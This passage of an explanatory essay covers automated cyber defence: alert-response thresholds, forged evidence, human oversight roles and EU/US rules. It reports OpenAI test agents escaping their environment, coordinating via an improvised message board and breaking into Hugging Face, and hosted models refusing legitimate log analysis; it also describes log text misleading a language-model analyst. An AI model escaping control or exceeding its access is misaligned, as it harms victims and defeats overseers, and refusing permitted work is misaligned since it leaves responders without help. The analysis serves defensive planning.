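MITRE is developing tools that could make automated testing more common. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that try prompt injection on an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers. Cunningham and Dotter report no test results. Running prepared scripts is also closer to replaying old attacks than to adaptive testing.

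An automated search also optimizes only for the goal it is given. A program scored on evasion isn't steered toward discovering that 150 forged answers can cut off the office's DNS. To find that attack, the red team would have to let the program forge sender addresses and give it points when the test lookup fails.

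## Dividing decisions between the system and people during an attack

However carefully the office has tested its defence, the system or a person has to act on each alert before anyone knows for certain what caused it. One rule is to act when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected loss from acting wrongly. Write $p$ for the chance that the alert is true, $M$ for the loss that the action would prevent, and $W$ for the loss if the action is a mistake. The rule is then to act if

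$$pM > (1-p)W.$$

Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being true and a missed attack costs 50 units. Waiting has an expected loss of $0.9\times50=45$. Wrongly isolating a workstation costs 5 units, so isolating it has an expected loss of only $0.1\times5=0.5$, and the system should go ahead. Wrongly blocking the DNS resolver costs 2,000 units, which gives an expected loss of 200, so the system should leave the resolver alone. (If a unit is $10, the 2,000 units equal the $20,000 that the office loses in an hour without DNS.)

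Rearranging the rule gives $W/(M+W)$ as the lowest probability that justifies each action. This is 9.1% for the workstation and 97.6% for the resolver. A team that sets one threshold for every response will therefore either isolate too few workstations or block too many important services.

### What forged evidence does to the 90%

The software probably reports 90% because 90 of the last 100 alerts of this kind were true. That record is useful only while the mix of events stays the same. If the office normally gets ten such alerts a month, nine of them true, and an attacker triggers 40 false ones, only 9 of the 50 are true, or 18%, although the software may still display 90%. Isolating a workstation still makes sense, because the expected loss is 9 units from waiting and 4.1 from isolating it by mistake. The attacker would have to add about 90 false alerts to change that. Blocking the resolver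 was already a bad idea, and its expected loss rises to 1,640 units.

The 90% may also not be the probability that the action will help. A detector may assign a 90% probability that some packets are hostile, but blocking their source address helps only if they really came from it. If only one in 20 such hostile packets did, the probability that blocking helps is $0.9\times0.05=4.5\%$. That is too low even for an action that disrupts as little as isolating a workstation.

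Repeated alerts make the problem worse when software treats them as independent. Suppose the software starts from even odds that the resolver is attacking, and counts each alert as nine times as likely if it is attacking as if it isn't. One alert raises the probability of an attack to 90%. A second raises the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, which is enough to justify the block under the rule. But the second alert may come from a language-model analyst whose only evidence was the first alert.

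An attacker can also exaggerate $M$. If text in a log causes the language-model analyst to classify a port scan as the start of a ransomware attack, the loss from waiting might appear to be 4,500 units instead of 45, and the rule would then favour blocking the resolver. The team should count only losses that this action would prevent, and blocking the resolver does little about ransomware that is already encrypting a laptop.

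### Limits on what the system may do alone

The rule still understates the harm of blocking the resolver, because it counts the 2,000 units only when the alert is false. The office loses DNS whether the alert is true or false, so no amount of evidence makes the block worthwhile. The office should extend the resolver's exemption to a list of services that the system may never block by itself, such as the login server and the backups.

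For other disruptive actions, the system should require confirmation from a source that the same attacker can't easily write to. For example, a workstation's record of a strange new program can support an alert from the network detector. The office can also run a limited test of whether a packet came from the resolver. Every router that forwards a packet lowers a counter in it by one, so packets from the same place usually arrive with the same few values. In *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses*, Rizvi, Mirkovic and colleagues combined this check with a list of known resolvers and found that it worked well against forged traffic. An unusual value is a good reason not to blame the resolver, though a change of route can also cause one. The usual value is weaker evidence that the packet is genuine, since a forger can choose the starting number and may guess right.

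The system should also prefer small actions that it can reverse. Rizvi and colleagues designed an automated defence for the DNS root servers, the top of the DNS hierarchy, which attackers try to overwhelm with queries. When a server is close to overload, the software tests several filters, alone and in combination, on a sample of captured packets and installs the best option. It keeps checking and changes the filters if the attack changes. On recordings of ten real attacks, it chose within 3 seconds and blocked at most 2% of legitimate traffic.

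The same kind of trial would have shown the harm in the office's resolver block. On one minute of recorded traffic, the block would remove all 4,000 genuine answers along with the 150 forged ones. Dropping only the answers that match no query would remove the forgeries and the 40 late answers, which are 1% of the genuine ones. Laptops ignore unmatched answers anyway, so dropping them would disrupt almost nothing.

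An average loss of 2% could still conceal serious damage. Rizvi and colleagues note that some resolvers send the root a few queries a day and others thousands a second, so the lost 2% might include every query from one resolver that serves a great many people. They also expect sophisticated attackers to try to trick the defence into filtering a legitimate resolver. *Autonomous Cyber Defense Against Dynamic Multi-strategy Infrastructural DDoS Attacks* describes a learned defence that can slow or reroute traffic as well as filter it, and is designed to tolerate a detector's mistakes. In experiments with real and simulated attacks, the defence delivered about 96–98% of harmless traffic.

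Every automatic block should expire. If a mistaken resolver block lasts ten minutes instead of an hour, the loss falls from 2,000 units to about 333. But the rule could then allow a block that it should reject. If the block has a 90% chance of being correct, the expected loss from a mistake is 33 units, less than the 45 from waiting, so the rule would allow it. At the more realistic 4.5%, the expected loss is 318 units from blocking and about 2 from waiting. An attacker could also renew the block by sending more forged packets, so the system should need a person's approval to block the same address a second time.

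The system needs a cap on simultaneous blocks because small mistakes can add up. Wrongly isolating one workstation does 5 units of harm, but wrongly isolating all 400 does 2,000, as much as losing the resolver. A cap of ten limits this harm to 50. The cap also helps a real worm, because if it infects 100 machines, 90 stay connected until someone raises the limit. The system should alert a person as soon as it reaches the cap. Outside addresses need a separate cap, because an attacker could fill a shared one with forged addresses and leave no room for isolating infected workstations.

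Finally, the office needs a way to keep working without the AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

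The replacement covers refusals by a hosted model, but it can also be deceived or fail. The office should keep fixed rules that raise alerts without a learned model, a printed list of telephone numbers, and a way to reach the router by its numerical address, since its name may not work when DNS is down. If the AI stops responding, the fixed rules shouldn't gain more power to block.

### Who decides what

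Some decisions have to stay with people, and the office should name in advance who will make each one. One person may have several of these roles in a small office, but each role needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

The duty analyst may lift any automatic block without asking permission. They may also turn off automatic responses while leaving detection on, so the two need separate switches. Mistakenly blocking a shared service usually does more harm each minute than mistakenly releasing a block, and the analyst can restore a block in seconds.

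An incident lead approves severe actions, such as disconnecting a server that everyone uses. If neither the lead nor the deputy answers within five minutes, the analyst follows the default that the office wrote in advance for that service. For the resolver, the default is to leave it connected.

The investigator looking for deception should be someone who didn't approve the action. They ask who could have written each piece of evidence and who gains from the response. A network engineer restores service without waiting for the investigator's findings. The person in charge of the model decides when it may retrain, and keeps data from the incident out of training until the investigator has finished.

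People with the authority to stop a system may still let it run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The attack that hit Hugging Face began on 9 July.

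Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the attack, but a rule such as "stop first if an agent goes where it has no permission" would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call. In the office, the equivalent rule is that if lookups fail just after an automatic block, the analyst lifts the block before investigating.

### The DNS incident, minute by minute

If the office changes its internet provider and nobody updates the list of protected services, the list still contains the old resolver, so the system can block the new one.

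| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 150 forged answers arrive within a minute, along with the usual 40 late ones | |
| 9:01 | The detector labels them hostile, and the resolver's address is blocked for ten minutes | The system |
| 9:02 | The test lookup fails, and the monitoring software telephones the duty analyst | |
| 9:04 | The analyst sees that the office depends on the blocked address, and lifts the block | Duty analyst |
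| 9:05 | The analyst switches off automatic blocking of outside addresses but leaves detection on | Duty analyst |
| 9:07 | The engineer checks lookups on several machines and corrects the list of protected services | Network engineer |
| 9:08 | Another 150 forged answers cause an alarm but no block | |
| 9:15 | The investigator finds unusual router counters in the unmatched answers and calls the provider | Investigator |
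| 9:40 | The provider finds no sign that its resolver sent the extra packets | |
| 10:00 | The engineer has checked the rest of the list, and automatic blocking resumes | Incident lead |
| 16:00 | The morning's events stay out of the night's retraining | Person in charge of the model |

The block lasts three minutes and costs 100 units, at 2,000 units an hour. If nobody had answered the telephone, the block would have expired at 9:11 after costing about 333 units, and the system would have needed approval to renew it. Cached lookups would reduce both figures.

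At 9:04 the analyst doesn't know whether the packets are forged, but the office needs its resolver either way. The telephone alert should therefore start with the failed lookup and the latest block. If it started with the language-model analyst's summary, "the resolver is attacking the office", someone might leave the block in place, because reviewers readily accept a machine's conclusions.

Switching off automatic blocking at 9:05 also weakens the network's defenses. For 55 minutes, only the fixed firewall rules and the analyst's manual blocks protect it from outside attackers, though the system can still isolate infected workstations. The analyst accepts this risk because a list that was wrong about the resolver may also be wrong about other services that changed at the same time.

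The investigator should also search the logs from before and during the outage for an intrusion that the forged packets might have been meant to hide. Labeling the stored events "attack by the resolver" would wrongly teach the detector that the resolver was the attacker, so "forged answers, sender unknown" is a better label.

### Whether there is time for a person

Some attacks move faster than any person can review them. According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first machine. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the theft of data began within four minutes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. When one group of criminals broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight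 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Both companies sell security services and have a commercial interest in making speed sound urgent. The 22 seconds measures the hand-off between the two groups, not the time before a ransomware attack. Kutscher explains that the hand-off is almost immediate because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. A routine malware alert may therefore be the only warning before something worse, and Kutscher recommends giving such alerts high priority.

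Kutscher's other figures make a quick decision seem less urgent. The median intruder was inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, and for espionage the median was 122 days. Ten minutes of review adds very little to delays that long. In 48% of cases the organisation first heard about the intrusion from someone else.

Suppose that checking an alert takes ten minutes and $q$ is the chance that the attacker does the damage in that time. The expected loss from checking first is then $pqM$. If the attacker always needs less than ten minutes, $q$ is 1 and the loss is 45 units, as before. That is still far more than the 0.5 units at risk from isolating a workstation and far less than the 200 from blocking the resolver. Even the 27-second intruder therefore doesn't justify letting the system block the resolver. Faster attacks are a reason to automate actions that risk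 little, and they make it more important to decide beforehand about those that risk a lot.

People cite the Hugging Face intrusion as an argument for fast AI defence, but the intruding agents were inside for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They entered the company's main systems on Saturday, 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. This timeline doesn't support the claim in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that the company detected the intruders "almost instantly" with the help of AI agents.

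Hugging Face says a language model sorted its security alerts, and the connections between them revealed the intrusion. It says that after the detection, other AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out which credentials the intruders had touched and to separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The delay seems to have occurred between the first signals and the response. Several security tools had detected something, but the system didn't raise the alerts' severity in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later technical report. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Detecting an intrusion on Saturday is of limited use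 if nobody acts until Monday. An automatic response could also have helped, for instance by isolating the first suspicious machine for an hour while calling a person. The intruders' many failed attempts may have made them easier to notice, but the attempts also gave the defenders more to read. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning about "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

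People also make mistakes under pressure. *The importance of optimizing DNS filtering when under attack* (Hardaker, 2024) describes how operators respond when someone floods their DNS servers. They often filter on the first feature they notice, which can block legitimate queries and let part of the attack through. In an attack on the DNS root server run by the University of Southern California, most of the hostile packets were 554 bytes long. A filter for that length would have missed other attack queries, which asked for www.example.com.

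Hardaker accepts that operators may need a rough filter at first, and recommends looking for further features to refine it. His one-page note doesn't measure how often operators get filters wrong, but it is enough to show that a decision isn't careful just because a person makes it. Hardaker also helped design the automated root-server defence, whose 3 seconds and 2% are hard to match by hand.

That defence works because people decided in advance which filters the software could use, how to estimate the damage and when to remove a filter. The software could also do the same trial run before the duty analyst blocked an address by hand, applying the block to the last minute of recorded traffic and showing that 4,000 genuine DNS answers would be lost.

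There may be no general answer to whether AI's speed helps attackers or defenders more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined nine arguments for each side and 48 further claims about cyber conflict, and concluded that AI will help with some parts of defence and hinder others. One attacker advantage he lists is that defence has to be reliable. An attacker's program can fail thousands of times with little consequence, as it did at Hugging Face, but a defensive system may shut down the business it protects with one bad automatic decision.

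### Guidance and law

Official guidance in the United States is unfinished. NIST published its preliminary draft in December 2025, written by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026 and NIST held working sessions that spring, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft has "AI".)

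NIST encourages both automation and oversight. Its presentation on the profile lists automated incident response among the opportunities for AI in defence. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the draft emphasises human oversight of actions taken through AI and recommends dedicated lines of communication so that problems reach the right people faster. The office can pursue both aims if it automates low-impact, reversible actions and knows whom to call about the others.

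The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The two articles cover many of the dangers that an AI-based security system faces.

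Yet a tool used only for cybersecurity will often fall outside them. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and important digital networks. But Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also exclude these components, according to summaries by the law firms Addleshaw Goddard and Cuatrecasas. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) notes that the draft isn't binding and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

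This exclusion is awkward when a defence can cause the kind of harm that the Act is meant to prevent. Under an amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, a "safety function" depends on whether the system's maker intends it to prevent risks to people's health and safety or to property. But the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure would endanger people. The European Commission gives the example of a system meant to save farm chemicals that could spray someone standing nearby. A network defence that wrongly disconnects a hospital's equipment could also endanger patients. Recital 55 suggests that the Act would still treat it as a cybersecurity tool, and a court might have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

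The exclusion may not cover security functions inside products either. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission interpretation that treats AI-based cybersecurity components of wireless devices as high-risk. A learned detector built into a Wi-Fi router might therefore face stricter rules than the same detector on a separate server. It is unclear whether that interpretation survives the 2026 amendment. Security software that also rates employees' behaviour for their managers is no longer used solely for cybersecurity, and could fall under the Act's separate high-risk category for employment.

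Even for systems on the Act's high-risk list, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to a summary on Mondaq. An office buying a detector before then can put some of the same requirements into its contract. It could ask the vendor for a control that stops automatic blocking without stopping detection, a record of the evidence behind each block, and a way to test a block on recorded traffic before applying it. The office itself has to make sure that an employee with permission to use that control is available when it's needed, because the vendor can't provide one.
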